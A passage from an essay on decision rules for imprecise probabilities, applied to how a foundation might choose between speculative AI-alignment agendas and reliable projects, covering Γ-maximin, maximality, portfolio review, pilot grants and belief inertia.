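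Excluding zero from the set of probabilities preserves Pascal's argument, but it doesn't preserve the case for S when the payoff is finite. Rinard gives the example of a person whose probability could be anything above 0 and below 1 percent. An infinite reward has infinite expected value on all of those functions. If the reward is instead a billion units, and the set still contains every positive probability up to some limit, then one function gives success a one-in-a-trillion chance and makes S worth 0.001. However large the finite payoff, some function makes S worth less than R, so Γ-maximin and maximality treat S just as they would if zero were in the set. A funder who wants to argue from huge stakes therefore needs a definite lower bound above zero, which open-mindedness doesn't supply. That bound would have to come from evidence, such as a record of comparable programmes in which at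 least one in ten thousand succeeded.

Treating the payoff as infinite doesn't settle the choice between S and R. Hájek (2003) observes that if believing in God has infinite expected value, so does tossing a coin and believing only if it lands heads, because half of infinity is still infinite. So does going for a beer, since you might end up believing anyway. Likewise, if success for S had infinite value, funding R would also have infinite expected value as long as another funder might later pay for S.

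### Possible harm

So far S could fail but could not make anything worse. Suppose it also has a chance $h$, between 0 and 2 percent, of causing a loss of 100, and that the evidence allows any combination of $h$ and $p$. The expected value of S is now $100p - 100h$. At worst it is $0.1 - 2 = -1.9$, and at best it is still 10.

Before this change, S was better on every function than leaving the money unused. Now it is worse on some of them, so maximality permits the funder to do nothing. Γ-maximin forbids S even when doing nothing is the only alternative. With a floor of zero, by contrast, S ties with doing nothing on one function and beats it on all the others. A funder can then break the tie with the sensible principle that an option which is sometimes better and never worse should be chosen.

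Multiplying the stakes no longer settles the matter either. If success and harm both become a thousand times larger, the range runs from −1,900 to 10,000. S is still better than nothing on some functions and worse on others, just as before, and its value under Γ-maximin is now far lower. Higher stakes help only if the benefit grows and the harm doesn't. With the loss fixed at 100, S beats doing nothing on every function once success is worth more than 2,000, and beats R once it is worth more than 4,000. But arguments from enormous stakes usually rely on the size of the whole future, and a mistake could lose that future too.

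Under α-maximin, where α is the weight a funder gives the best case, S scores $-1.9 + 11.9\alpha$. Larger stakes raise that score if α is above about 0.16 and lower it if α is below. With an α of 0.25, S scores about 1.1, which is better than nothing but less than R. Doubling the stakes raises the score to about 2.2, and the funder switches to S. With an α of 0.1, S scores −0.7, and every increase in the stakes lowers it further. A funder who uses minimax regret chooses S over R in the original version, where S can fall short by 3.9 and R by 8, and still chooses S as the stakes rise.

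The range of values for S also depends on whether the estimates of success and harm are connected. Suppose the people who expect S to achieve most also think it most dangerous, because both judgements reflect how powerful they expect the theory to be, and that $h$ is a fifth of $p$ on every function. The chance of harm still goes as high as 2 percent, but S is now worth $80p$, which runs from 0.08 to 8. It is therefore better than nothing on every function, and large enough stakes again put it ahead of R. The range reaches −1.9 only if some function combines the lowest chance of success with the highest chance of harm. Asking advisers for the two ranges separately would not show whether any of them holds both of those estimates.

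When the estimates aren't connected, the test is whether the lowest chance of success is higher than the highest chance of harm. If $h$ could be at most 0.05 percent, S would be worth at least 0.05, and a larger payoff would work as before, even if the harm grew with it. A single credible adviser who put $h$ at 0.11 percent would undo this.

### Is the floor positive for work on AI risk?

Greaves and MacAskill are among the most confident defenders of a positive floor. They argue that the best uses of money today are mostly those that improve the far future, in a paper that also appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). To show what it would take to deny this, they describe a very pessimistic set of assumptions. The future contains only $10^{14}$ people in expectation, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 percent, and a billion dollars of careful spending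 removes 0.001 percent of that risk. The money then saves

$$10^{14} \times 10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10{,}000$$

lives in expectation, or 0.001 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be unreasonable to hold exactly these beliefs. They also think that no reasonable set contains even one function on which AI work does so little, though they admit that this second claim is "less clear".

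The second claim is also weaker than they need. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that malaria nets save a child's life for about $4,500, so $100 saves about 0.022 lives. For AI work to beat nets on every function, a reasonable set would have to exclude any function on which $100 of AI work saves fewer than 0.022 lives, including some that are twenty times more favourable than the one they reject. They could reply that the other figures are also very low. Raising the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.001 percent to 1 percent, near the bottom of the published estimates of extinction risk that they cite, would multiply the result by a thousand. That is a good answer to doubts about how much the work achieves, but it doesn't address a function on which the work does more harm than good.

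Mogensen argues that indirect effects can upset even comparisons that look obvious. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child, which seems a poor use of money when a smaller sum spent on nets could save a life. But he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. By the same arithmetic, saving one life does harm overall if it also raises the risk of extinction by more than one in ten quadrillion. Nets affect population, economic growth and the environment, and nobody can measure how these affect extinction risk that precisely. The huge stakes make the choice harder because they magnify effects whose direction nobody knows. Mogensen concludes that a reasonable set contains some functions that favour the wish, and that maximality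 therefore permits a donor to pay for it.

E-admissibility might still forbid the wish. If nets are harmful on some function because they lead to overpopulation, family planning would probably do more good than a wish on that function. Mogensen raises this possibility, but isn't sure that a reliable enough alternative exists for every such function. The same reasoning could apply to a funder who does nothing because S might be harmful. On a function where S is harmful, paying someone to guard against that harm might well be better than leaving the money unused.

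Mogensen then doubts that maximality would make work on AI risk obligatory. There is no good evidence that efforts to steer the far future succeed, and we can't expect any soon because the results take too long to observe. This supports a low floor more clearly than a negative one, since it doesn't show that the research backfires. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is as likely to be counterproductive as to succeed. But under maximality, the work is not obligatory if this is true on even one probability function that the evidence leaves open. Mogensen concedes that he can't prove that a reasonable set of functions is spread out enough to include one like this. He relies on intuition, and thinks the burden of proof falls on those who don't share it.

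### Consequences nobody has foreseen

DiGiovanni gives the most developed argument that even the direction of the effect is unclear. He published it in 2025 and summarized it in June 2026 for the essay competition described earlier. People can think of only some of the ways the future might go, and can describe those only roughly. "AI takes over", for example, covers many different futures, some much worse than others. To value a grant by its total consequences, a funder must judge how good each of these rough possibilities is and also assign a value to everything nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni argues that the evidence permits many ways of doing this, and that whether the grant does any good depends on which one the funder uses.

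He illustrates this with work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are not trustworthy. His figures are admittedly guesses. Suppose that the work lowers the chance that AI systems permanently take control of the future by 2 percentage points. Of these, 1 point goes to a future run by benevolent people, 0.1 to one run by malevolent people, and 0.9 to everything else. Let the AI-run future be worth 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2, and everything else 0. If the benevolent future is worth 2, the work adds

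$$-0.02 \times 0.7 + 0.01 \times 2 - 0.001 \times 0.2 = 0.0058.$$

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the total is −0.0122. The work prevents an AI takeover equally well in both cases, and the sign changes because people may do less good with the future than one expects. In another pair of cases, DiGiovanni keeps the values fixed but has the work raise the chance of a takeover by half a point instead of lowering it by the same amount. The total again changes from positive to negative.

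Greaves and MacAskill also discuss unforeseen consequences. They imagine altruists in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. These altruists would not have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. Greaves and MacAskill still hold that a decision can be reasonable given what a person is able to consider, just as it can be reasonable for someone who lacks information. A funder can add a catch-all state to the calculation for everything nobody has thought of, but still has to choose a value for it. If the evidence permits both positive and negative values, the grant's expected value may again range from below zero to above it.

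DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unknown benefits and harms cancel out, because people don't discover possibilities at random. They notice the ones that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the possibilities they have missed may differ systematically from those they have found, and nobody knows in which direction.

Several critics, including Thornley and Vinding in their essays, accept that the consequences are this unclear and look for a different rule. The other essay that shared second prize defends a version of "bracketing", which sets aside the consequences a person can't assess and decides by the rest. In this version, one action is preferable if, as far as anyone can tell, it is better for someone and worse for nobody. This might let a funder judge S by its effects on the people it is meant to protect. But Mogensen objects that the result can depend on how one identifies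 people who don't exist yet. DiGiovanni expects that even a donation for malaria nets would turn out to be good for some future people and bad for others, with no clear balance between them.

*The Train to Arbitraryland*, another response to the argument, instead questions how far the uncertainty extends. Some comparisons between actions are clearly justified, and others would be arbitrary. If there is a point where comparisons stop being justified, someone should check that every realistic choice lies beyond it. This objection looks promising because DiGiovanni's conclusion is about all actions, while the figures for AI control show only that one kind of work could be net positive or net negative if the guessed ranges are reasonable. Narrower ranges could remove the negative cases, and deciding which ranges are too narrow takes judgement.

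After the competition, DiGiovanni corrected several misreadings. He claims that there are weighty considerations on both sides and no non-arbitrary way to compare them, so the balance of reasons favours neither action. He doesn't claim that there are no reasons to prefer one action to another, or that an action is unjustified merely because an unknown objection might exist. He also doesn't require anyone to have a formal proof or to know what a perfectly informed version of themselves would choose. He regards the difference between judging total consequences and making everyday predictions as one of degree. Our everyday estimates are also imprecise, but usually not enough to affect the choice.

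Many funders could still use a positive floor. A foundation chartered to reduce deaths from AI accidents over the next thirty years, for example, doesn't need to know how good the distant future will be. It might reasonably conclude that S is much less likely to cause harm than to succeed.

For a funder who does care about all consequences, the argument counts against R as much as against S, because the long-run effects of a better safety test are also unknown. If those effects could make R worth anything from −5 to 9, its worst case would be lower than S's worst case of −1.9, and Γ-maximin would favour S. Maximality would permit S, R or neither. A funder persuaded by DiGiovanni can therefore decline to fund S, but can't justify choosing R by claiming that its results are certain.

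## One grant at a time or the whole portfolio

Several projects with uncertain odds can sometimes guarantee a gain when funded together. The running example doesn't show this because its funder has only one grant to give and only one agenda with unclear odds. Foundations usually choose among many proposals, and under some decision rules a panel's choices depend on whether it judges the proposals separately or together.

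### Two agendas with opposite assumptions

Suppose researchers disagree about whether very capable AI systems will have stable internal goals. One proposal, the goals agenda, is to develop a method for finding and changing such goals, which is useless if the systems don't have any. Another, the habits agenda, is to train good habits one situation at a time, which works only if there are no stable goals to override them. Each needs money that would otherwise produce 10 units of value, and produces 25 units if its assumption is true. Given the funder's evidence, the probability $x$ that the systems will have stable goals could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

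| Decision | Net expected value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the goals agenda only | $25x - 10$ | −7.5 | 10 |
| Fund the habits agenda only | $15 - 25x$ | −5 | 12.5 |
| Fund both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fund neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A panel that applies Γ-maximin to each proposal separately rejects both agendas, because the lowest expected net return is −7.5 for the goals agenda and −5 for the habits agenda, while funding nothing returns 0. If the panel applies the same rule to the four possible portfolios (neither agenda, either one alone, or both), it funds both. Exactly one of the two agendas' assumptions is true, so the pair costs 20 and returns 25 whichever it is, for a net gain of 5.

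Maximality permits a panel that considers the proposals separately to reject each of them, so it may end up funding neither. If the panel considers them together, maximality rules out rejecting both, since funding both is better than funding neither by 5 on every probability function. The panel still doesn't have to fund both, because funding only the goals agenda is best if $x$ is above 60 percent, and funding only the habits agenda is best if $x$ is below 40 percent.

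Milder caution doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. With an α of 0.25, which was enough to fund S, the goals agenda is worth about −3.1 and the habits agenda about −0.6, so a panel that scores them separately still rejects both. Under the midpoint rule or minimax regret, the panel would fund both agendas even when scoring them separately.

### Elga's case for precise probabilities

These two grants have the same payoffs as the pair of bets described earlier, which Elga (2010) uses in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* to argue against ranges of probabilities. His main premise is that a rational person who knows that both bets are coming, and that their opinion won't change in between, will accept at least one. Anyone who maximises expected value with a single probability always accepts at least one.

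Elga then finds no rule he can accept that lets people with a range of probabilities satisfy the premise. Permissive rules allow them to reject both bets. The midpoint rule doesn't, but under it someone whose range for a claim is 10 to 80 percent should pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. Evidence that is too vague to justify a probability of exactly 45 percent also seems too vague to justify a price of exactly $45.

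Alternatively, choosing might narrow the range. A funder who rejected the habits agenda would then have to believe that $x$ is at least 60 percent. But the funder learns nothing about AI systems by rejecting a proposal.

That leaves rules about plans or sequences, which require a funder who has turned down the habits agenda to fund the goals agenda. Two foundations with the same beliefs and aims illustrate Elga's objection. One rejected the habits agenda last month, and the other never received it. Both are now considering the goals agenda, and funding it would have the same consequences for each. It is hard to see why only the first would be required to fund it. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities.

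This conclusion would give the funder of S only limited help, because Elga allows that the same evidence may permit several precise probabilities. Two rational funders could still settle on 1 percent and 5 percent and reach opposite decisions about the grant. People still use the argument in debates about priorities. Vasco Grilo (2026) shared Elga's article on an online forum, agreed that probabilities should be precise, and gave this as a reason not to worry about arguments like DiGiovanni's, which depend on imprecise probabilities.

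The premise rests on intuition. Elga says he has no further argument for it and asks readers to vividly imagine someone who rejects both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, adds that the usual ban on choosing a dominated option doesn't establish the premise, because the person decides on one bet and then the other, and never chooses directly between taking both and taking neither. A review panel that reads both proposals on the same day does have that direct choice, so it can avoid Elga's problem without giving up its range of probabilities.

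### Looking ahead to the next proposal

If the proposals come at different times, a funder can still consider the second when deciding on the first. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich use this idea to defend Γ-maximin. For example, if the habits agenda comes first, the funder can work backwards from the second decision.

1. If the funder has already backed the habits agenda, adding the goals agenda brings the total to a certain 5. Leaving it out risks a total of −5. The funder adds it.
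2. If the funder has turned down the habits agenda, the goals agenda on its own could be worth −7.5. The funder turns it down too.
3. The first decision is therefore a choice between 5 and 0, and the funder backs the habits agenda.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepts that Γ-maximin escapes his criticism when a person reasons this way.

The first step works only if the funder evaluates the new grant together with the one already made. If the panel instead considers the goals grant by itself, the difference it makes is still $25x - 10$, with a worst case of −7.5, and the panel rejects it however carefully it looks ahead. The funder therefore has to apply Γ-maximin to the results of the whole programme.

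The funder also has to predict the second decision, which may be hard if a different panel will make it. Let $c$ be the chance that the next panel funds the goals agenda once the habits agenda has its grant. At worst, funding the habits agenda is worth $5c - 5(1-c) = 10c - 5$, which is better than nothing only if $c$ is above one half. A cautious first panel that expects its successors to judge each proposal separately should therefore reject the habits agenda.

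Mahtani (2016) explains in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that permissive rules can't use this defence. Maximality permits either decision about the second agenda whatever the funder did first, so knowing that the funder follows it doesn't help predict the choice. Chandler proves this for a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, which also assumes that the person is sure they will remember their first choice, keep the same beliefs and choose rationally later. Γ-maximin satisfies this version, while maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance violate it.

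Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong. They would fault a rule for forcing someone into a sure loss, but not for permitting one. Their reply defends the rationality of a person who follows such a rule, but a foundation would still want to avoid the loss of 5 that the rule permits.

Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, treats permissibility as sometimes indeterminate. An action is determinately permissible if it is permissible according to every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible according to none. If it is permissible according to only some, there is no fact about whether it is permissible. Rejecting the goals agenda and rejecting the habits agenda each fall into this last group. Rejecting both is permissible according to no function, so it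 is determinately impermissible. This describes the panel's situation well, but it doesn't settle what the panel should do with the first proposal if the panel must decide before seeing the second.

Under the rule in Sud's (2013) *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, the funder must not start a sequence of choices that is not best on any probability function in the set, if it can avoid doing so. Turning down the first agenda could lead to turning down both, so the funder must accept the first. This prevents the loss, but it also guarantees a grant to whichever group applies first.

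All these replies assume that the funder knows a second proposal is coming. *Combining Bets* (2008), a philosophy blog post that discusses the same pair of bets, raises the case where the person offered the first bet doesn't know about the second. A foundation that doesn't know another group is about to apply can't be blamed for judging the first proposal alone. But it can often find out by asking researchers who work from the opposite assumption whether they also need money.

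### When both assumptions could be wrong

The gain is certain only if one of the two agendas is sure to be right. Suppose instead that they can't both be right, and that the chance that one of them is right is $k$. Funding both then has an expected value of $25k - 20$, which is positive only if $k$ is above 80 percent. If the funder's evidence allows up to a 30 percent chance that both are wrong, the expected value could be as low as −2.5, and a panel using Γ-maximin would reject the pair even when considering the two grants together.

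Most speculative agendas are much further from guaranteeing a gain. If a foundation funds two agendas like S, each with at most a 10 percent chance of success, there is at least an 80 percent chance that neither works. The foundation might try to make up for this by funding many more.

### A hundred long shots

Suppose a foundation can fund 100 agendas like S, each worth 100 if it succeeds. They all have the same chance of success, somewhere between 0.1 and 10 percent, and given that chance, they succeed or fail independently. The foundation must decide on all of them at once. Its alternative is 100 reliable projects like R, worth 200 in total.

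| Shared chance of success | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Expected value of the 100 agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 63% | 100 |
| 2% | 2 | 87% | 200 |
| 10% | 10 | over 99.9% | 1,000 |

The expected number of successes still varies by a factor of a hundred, and the break-even probability is still 2 percent. Γ-maximin still rejects the agendas, though the comparison is now 10 with 200 instead of 0.1 with 2. Maximality still permits either choice.

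Spreading money across many grants reduces the risk that none will succeed. If each grant is known to have a 10 percent chance of success, a single grant will probably produce nothing, while 100 grants will almost certainly produce something. But a foundation that doesn't know the chance can't tell whether it has made enough grants to get that protection. To have an even chance of at least one success, it would need 7 grants if each had a 10 percent chance and 693 if each had a 0.1 percent chance.

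The comparison also assumes that every success is worth another 100. If the agendas are different ways to reach the same result, and only the first success matters, all 100 agendas together can't be worth more than 100. The reliable projects are then better on every probability function.

### When spreading the money reduces ambiguity

Buchak has worked out when an ambiguity-averse donor should split donations among charities. Suppose a donor has $200 for two charities, and every $100 given to a charity adds either 1 or 2 units of good. Each charity has between a 25 and 75 percent chance of being the more effective kind. Giving everything to one charity adds between 2.5 and 3.5 units in expectation. With a weight (α) of 0.25 on the higher figure, that is worth 2.75.

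If both chances could be 25 percent at the same time, dividing the money gives the same range, so the donor gains nothing. If the two chances always add up to 100 percent, dividing the money adds exactly 3 units on every function, and the donor should divide it. Spreading money reduces ambiguity only if the probabilities constrain each other so that they can't all be at their lowest together. A risk-averse donor, by contrast, has a reason to spread the money whenever the charities' successes are less than perfectly correlated.

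The 100 agendas fail Buchak's test because they share one unknown rate, which could lower all their chances together. Giving each agenda its own unknown rate wouldn't help if the evidence allowed every rate to be 0.1 percent at once. Splitting funding between S and R, as minimizing maximum regret would require, doesn't make the odds of S any clearer either, because R's value doesn't rise when the chance of S falls.

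The probabilities can constrain each other even when the projects don't depend on the same event. Seamus Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, imagines drawing a ball from Ellsberg's urn, putting it back, and drawing again. The first draw settles bet I or II, and the second settles bet III or IV. He objects that Rinard's and Sud's rules, and a similar one by Sarah Moss, can't accommodate a firm preference for the unambiguous bets I and IV. He adds that Γ-maximin requires those bets, whether or not the person looks ahead.

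That last claim seems mistaken if the person adds up the payoffs. Bet II wins on black and bet III wins on anything else, so together they have an expected value of $100 whatever the proportion of black balls. Bets I and IV together are also worth $100. Although bets II and III are on different draws, their ambiguity cancels because they take opposite sides of the same unknown proportion. The ambiguity of the 100 agendas doesn't cancel, because they are all on the same side of their unknown success rate.

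Knowledge about a group of agendas can provide the constraint too. Suppose the foundation is sure that at least 20 of its 100 agendas have a 10 percent chance of success, but has no idea which. The others may have as little as 0.1 percent. Each agenda on its own could still be worth only 0.1, so a panel applying Γ-maximin to one at a time would reject all of them. Together they have at least

$$20 \times 0.1 + 80 \times 0.001 = 2.08$$

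expected successes, worth 208, which beats the 200 from the reliable projects on every function. The foundation would need good evidence for a claim like this, perhaps from the record of earlier programmes. But it may be easier to get than evidence about which agendas are the good ones.

The best choice also depends on what other funders are doing. Buchak notes that if many people already give to the first charity, a donor who wants to reduce ambiguity in the total should give everything to the second. By the same reasoning, a foundation that sees others backing the goals agenda may do better to fund only the habits agenda, even though this makes its own portfolio lopsided.

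### A portfolio of energy research

The closest real application concerns clean energy. *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis* (Baker, Bosetti and Salo, 2020) examines how a government should divide research money among solar power, nuclear power, carbon capture, electricity from biomass, and liquid biofuels. Three teams, at Harvard, the University of Massachusetts and the Italian institute FEEM, had separately asked experts how research spending would affect the cost and performance of these technologies. The three sets of answers differed enough to support different budgets.

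Each technology could receive a low, medium or high level of funding, which makes 243 possible portfolios. Baker and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations of future costs and efficiencies, and used a model of the economy and climate to estimate what it would cost to limit warming to about 2°C in each. For every portfolio, they averaged these costs using each team's probabilities and added the cost of the research. They discarded a portfolio if another had a lower total under all three teams' probabilities, which is essentially maximality applied to whole portfolios.

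Only 13 portfolios remained. All of them gave biomass electricity the high level of funding, and none gave nuclear power the low level. A government could act on both findings without deciding which team to believe. The list should probably be shorter, because by the study's printed costs, three of the 13 are more expensive than another portfolio on the list under all three teams' probabilities. Removing them doesn't change either finding. Two of the other ten are not the cheapest under any weighting of the teams, so E-admissibility would exclude them, as it excluded the compromise project M.

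The choice of rule still greatly affected the budget. Weighting the three teams equally selects a portfolio that spends $59 million a year on research, compared with $78 million under minimax regret and $239 million under Γ-maximin. Γ-maximin, the most cautious rule, spends the most because the study counts the total cost of meeting the climate target. That total is highest under the FEEM estimates, and under those estimates the larger programme also saves the most. Under the Massachusetts estimates, however, the Γ-maximin portfolio costs about $20 trillion in total, nearly $5 trillion more than the cheapest portfolio.

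Baker and colleagues call a project "core" if every remaining portfolio includes it, "exterior" if none does, and "borderline" if only some do. Core and exterior projects keep their status when better evidence narrows the set of probabilities, so a funder can act on them at once and focus its research on the borderline ones. In the energy study, the borderline choices were mainly how much to fund solar power and biofuels.

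An alignment funder could sort proposals the same way, but it would lack much of what made the energy study possible. The energy teams estimated costs and efficiencies that people will eventually be able to measure, and a model converted those estimates into dollars. No comparable model estimates how much a theory of agency would lower the chance of catastrophe. Each energy team also merged its own experts' opinions before the comparison, which removed some of the disagreement that an alignment funder would want to keep.

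Wider disagreement also leaves fewer firm results. Baker and colleagues warn that if beliefs differ enough, every project may be borderline. This happens in the running example, where S and R are each best on some functions and there is money for only one.

Even then, a panel may reach a firm conclusion by looking at groups of projects. Once the panel rules out funding neither the goals agenda nor the habits agenda, three options remain: goals alone, habits alone, or both. Neither agenda is in all three options, so both are borderline. But every option includes at least one of them, so the panel can be sure that it should fund at least one before deciding which.

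### How a panel should compare proposals

A panel should start by asking what each proposal assumes, and which other proposals would look better if that assumption were false. A single score for promise doesn't show this. Ten agendas with good scores may all depend on the same guess about how AI systems will develop. Funding two agendas with equally poor scores may protect the foundation if either one fails.

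Each adviser should then estimate the odds for every proposal, so that the panel can add up a combination's value for each adviser and then find the lowest total. Adding up the lowest value for each proposal instead gives the wrong answer. For the goals and habits agendas, it gives −7.5 plus −5, or −12.5, although the pair is worth 5 on every function. That sum combines one adviser's doubts about the first agenda with another's doubts about the second, and no one could consistently hold both.

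Ten proposals make 1,024 possible combinations, or only 120 if there is money for exactly three, so the arithmetic is manageable. Getting advisers to say how the proposals' chances of success are related is harder. If they can't, the panel shouldn't assume that funding many proposals makes its overall odds any more precise.

Joint review also takes longer, and some groups can't wait for the next round. A foundation can review urgent proposals separately if it takes its existing grants into account and tells the next panel which assumptions those grants depend on. If it has just funded the habits agenda, the panel should know that also funding the goals agenda would turn a possible loss of 5 into a certain gain of 5.

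## Pilot grants and whether imprecise funders learn

A foundation that can't settle the odds of S by discussion can try to get better evidence by funding a pilot, such as a few months' work on the riskiest part of the theory, and waiting for the result before it commits the full grant to S or R. The value of a pilot varies greatly between decision rules, and under one rule a single pilot is worth nothing.

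### Good and bad results

Suppose a pilot gives a good result with probability 0.8 if the agenda would eventually succeed, and with probability 0.05 if it would fail. By Bayes' rule, a good result changes the chance of success from $p$ to

$$\frac{0.8p}{0.8p + 0.05(1-p)}.$$

After a bad result, the funder uses 0.2 and 0.95 instead of 0.8 and 0.05. The funder updates every function in the set this way. After a good result, an adviser who started at 0.1 percent moves to 1.6 percent, and one who started at 10 percent moves to 64 percent.

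| Pilot results | Range for the chance of success | Γ-maximin | Minimax regret | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% to 10% | R | S | either |
| One good | 1.6% to 64% | R | S | either |
| Two good | 20% to 97% | S | S | S |
| One good, one bad | 0.3% to 27% | R | S | either |
| One bad | 0.02% to 2.3% | R | R | either |
| Two bad | 0.004% to 0.5% | R | R | R |

One good result makes the range of probabilities much wider, with the break-even probability of 2 percent still inside it. After two good results, the whole range is above 2 percent. Each good result multiplies the odds on every probability function by 16, so the whole range moves up while the ratio between the odds at its two ends stays the same.

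The table also doesn't show how lopsided the disagreement has become. After one good result, only functions that started below 0.13 percent still favour R. Γ-maximin therefore chooses R, while α-maximin funds S if it puts more than 0.7 percent weight on the best case. After one bad result, only functions that started above 8.8 percent still favour S.

These figures assume that the pilot is fairly good at distinguishing promising agendas from doomed ones. If a doomed agenda had a 20 percent chance of a good result instead of 5 percent, the funder would need two good results to reach the range of 1.6 to 64 percent. The higher figure may be more realistic for alignment, where experienced researchers often disagree about which of two proposals is better and may disagree about results too.

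### Planning one round or two

Suppose the pilot's cost comes on top of the main grant, and the funder plans to back S after a good result and R after a bad one. S then pays 100 with probability $0.8p$, and R pays 2 with probability $0.95 - 0.75p$. Before subtracting the cost of the pilot, the plan is worth

$$80p + 2(0.95 - 0.75p) = 1.9 + 78.5p.$$

If $p$ is 2 percent, this comes to 3.47, above the 2 that either project offers without a pilot. If $p$ is 0.1 percent, it comes to only 1.98, because a good result would almost certainly be a false positive. A funder using Γ-maximin would choose R whatever the pilot found, so the pilot is worth nothing to them.

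Two pilot rounds can be worth paying for even when one is not. Suppose the funder runs a second pilot only if the first goes well, and backs S only if both do. This plan is worth $1.995 + 62.725p$, which ranges from 2.06 to 8.27. It beats R on every function as long as each round costs less than about 0.055 units, or just under 3 percent of what R would yield. Γ-maximin therefore requires choosing the plan over R. Maximality also forbids funding R immediately if the funder can commit to the plan, and a funder who follows Bewley's rule and supports R by default would switch to the plan. Maximality still permits funding S immediately, because S is worth 10 on the most optimistic function.

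If the second pilot relies on the same mistaken assumption as the first, a doomed agenda that passed the first will probably pass the second too. Even with free pilots, the plan no longer beats R on every function if the probability of that second pass exceeds 63 percent. It also doesn't beat R on every function if the lowest chance of success is below about one in 12,500.

### Learning from other agendas

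A funder can also learn from agendas that other people have already tried. The statistician Walley proposed a method for cases with no prior information, such as predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag whose contents are unknown. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains how it works. After $a$ successes in $n$ attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds lies between

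$$\frac{a}{n+s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{a+s}{n+s}.$$

One can think of $s$ as a number of imaginary attempts added to the record. The low end of the range is the success rate if they all failed, and the high end is the rate if they all succeeded. Bernard suggests setting $s$ to 1 or 2. Before any real attempts, the range is 0 to 100 percent, and $s$ real attempts halve its width.

| Record of comparable agendas | Range with $s = 2$ | Expected value of S |
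|---|---|---|
| No successes in 18 | 0% to 10% | 0 to 10 |
| No successes in 50 | 0% to 3.8% | 0 to 3.8 |
| No successes in 98 | 0% to 2% | 0 to 2 |
| 1 success in 50 | 1.9% to 5.8% | 1.9 to 5.8 |
| 3 successes in 98 | 3% to 5% | 3 to 5 |

With $s$ at 2, S at best ties with R after 98 failures, and one more failure puts R ahead on every function. With $s$ at 1, the top of the range falls to 2 percent after only 49 failures. Bernard argues that $s$ should be at least 1 because the range then covers the differing conclusions of several standard statistical methods. This doesn't settle whether a funder should use 1 or 2, and after 60 failures that choice determines whether S is still ahead on any function.

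The method gives success the same range of probabilities however finely the funder divides up the outcomes, unlike giving every possible outcome equal weight. But it assumes that the agendas are like random draws from one population with a fixed success rate, so the funder must still decide which agendas are comparable.

The low end of the range stays at zero until an attempt succeeds. Failures lower only the top, while a first success on the 51st attempt would raise the bottom from zero to 1.9 percent. A funder using Γ-maximin considers only the worst case, so they won't pay for that attempt, because it has no chance of succeeding at the bottom of the range. A pilot doesn't help, since Bayes' rule leaves a chance of zero at zero. If every funder used Γ-maximin, none would fund the success that could change their minds, so a cautious funder has to rely on bolder ones to go first.

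### Beliefs that no evidence moves

Walley's method allows learning because $s$ limits how strongly each function in the set can resist new evidence. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, describes what happens without such a limit. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias, so your set includes every opinion about it, and the chance of heads ranges from 0 to 100 percent. You then see 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Every function in the set moves towards one half, but some started with so much weight on another value that the range stays the same. Philosophers call this belief inertia. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) similarly shows that if you start without prior information, you can't learn by updating a set in the standard way, however strong the data.

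James Joyce accepts this result for the coin. He argues that someone who knows nothing about its bias also doesn't know how the tosses should change their opinion. Vallinder replies that the problem extends well beyond the coin. If you keep every function that your evidence doesn't exclude, you must begin with the widest possible range for any claim that could be true or false, and most of those ranges will never shrink.

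Starting with a narrower range doesn't solve the problem. Vallinder proves that for any value inside the starting range, and any record of results, some permissible function ends up at exactly that value. A set that starts at 0.1 to 10 percent could therefore still cover that range after a thousand failures.

Vallinder also mentions a restriction meant to make learning possible, which limits the ratio of imaginary successes to imaginary failures that a function can start with. That seems mistaken, because a function could satisfy the limit and still start with a million imaginary attempts, so a few dozen real ones would hardly change it. The total number of imaginary attempts needs a limit, which $s$ provides.

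Funders can check their advisers for this kind of stubbornness. Suppose two advisers both say 10 percent, but one reasons as if from 2 successes in 20 attempts and the other as if from 100 in 1,000. After 50 real failures, the first adviser's estimate falls to 2.9 percent and the second's only to 9.5 percent. The funder could have found this difference beforehand by asking each adviser how many failures would halve their estimate. The first would have said 20 and the second 1,000.

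But any such limit goes beyond the evidence, and defenders of sets adopted sets to avoid going beyond it. Vallinder concludes that they must let people choose their starting set partly for subjective reasons, which removes much of their advantage over defenders of single probabilities. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, is more optimistic and argues that a large class of sets doesn't suffer from inertia. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, looks for a solution in constraints on the set as a whole. A funder can accept some arbitrariness, because even a rough limit makes learning possible. But if the verdict changes between an $s$ of 1 and an $s$ of 2, the record isn't enough to settle it.

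### When free evidence is unwelcome

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected value with a single probability function never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. They could always ignore the evidence and choose as they would have without it, so being able to respond to it can't lower their expected value.

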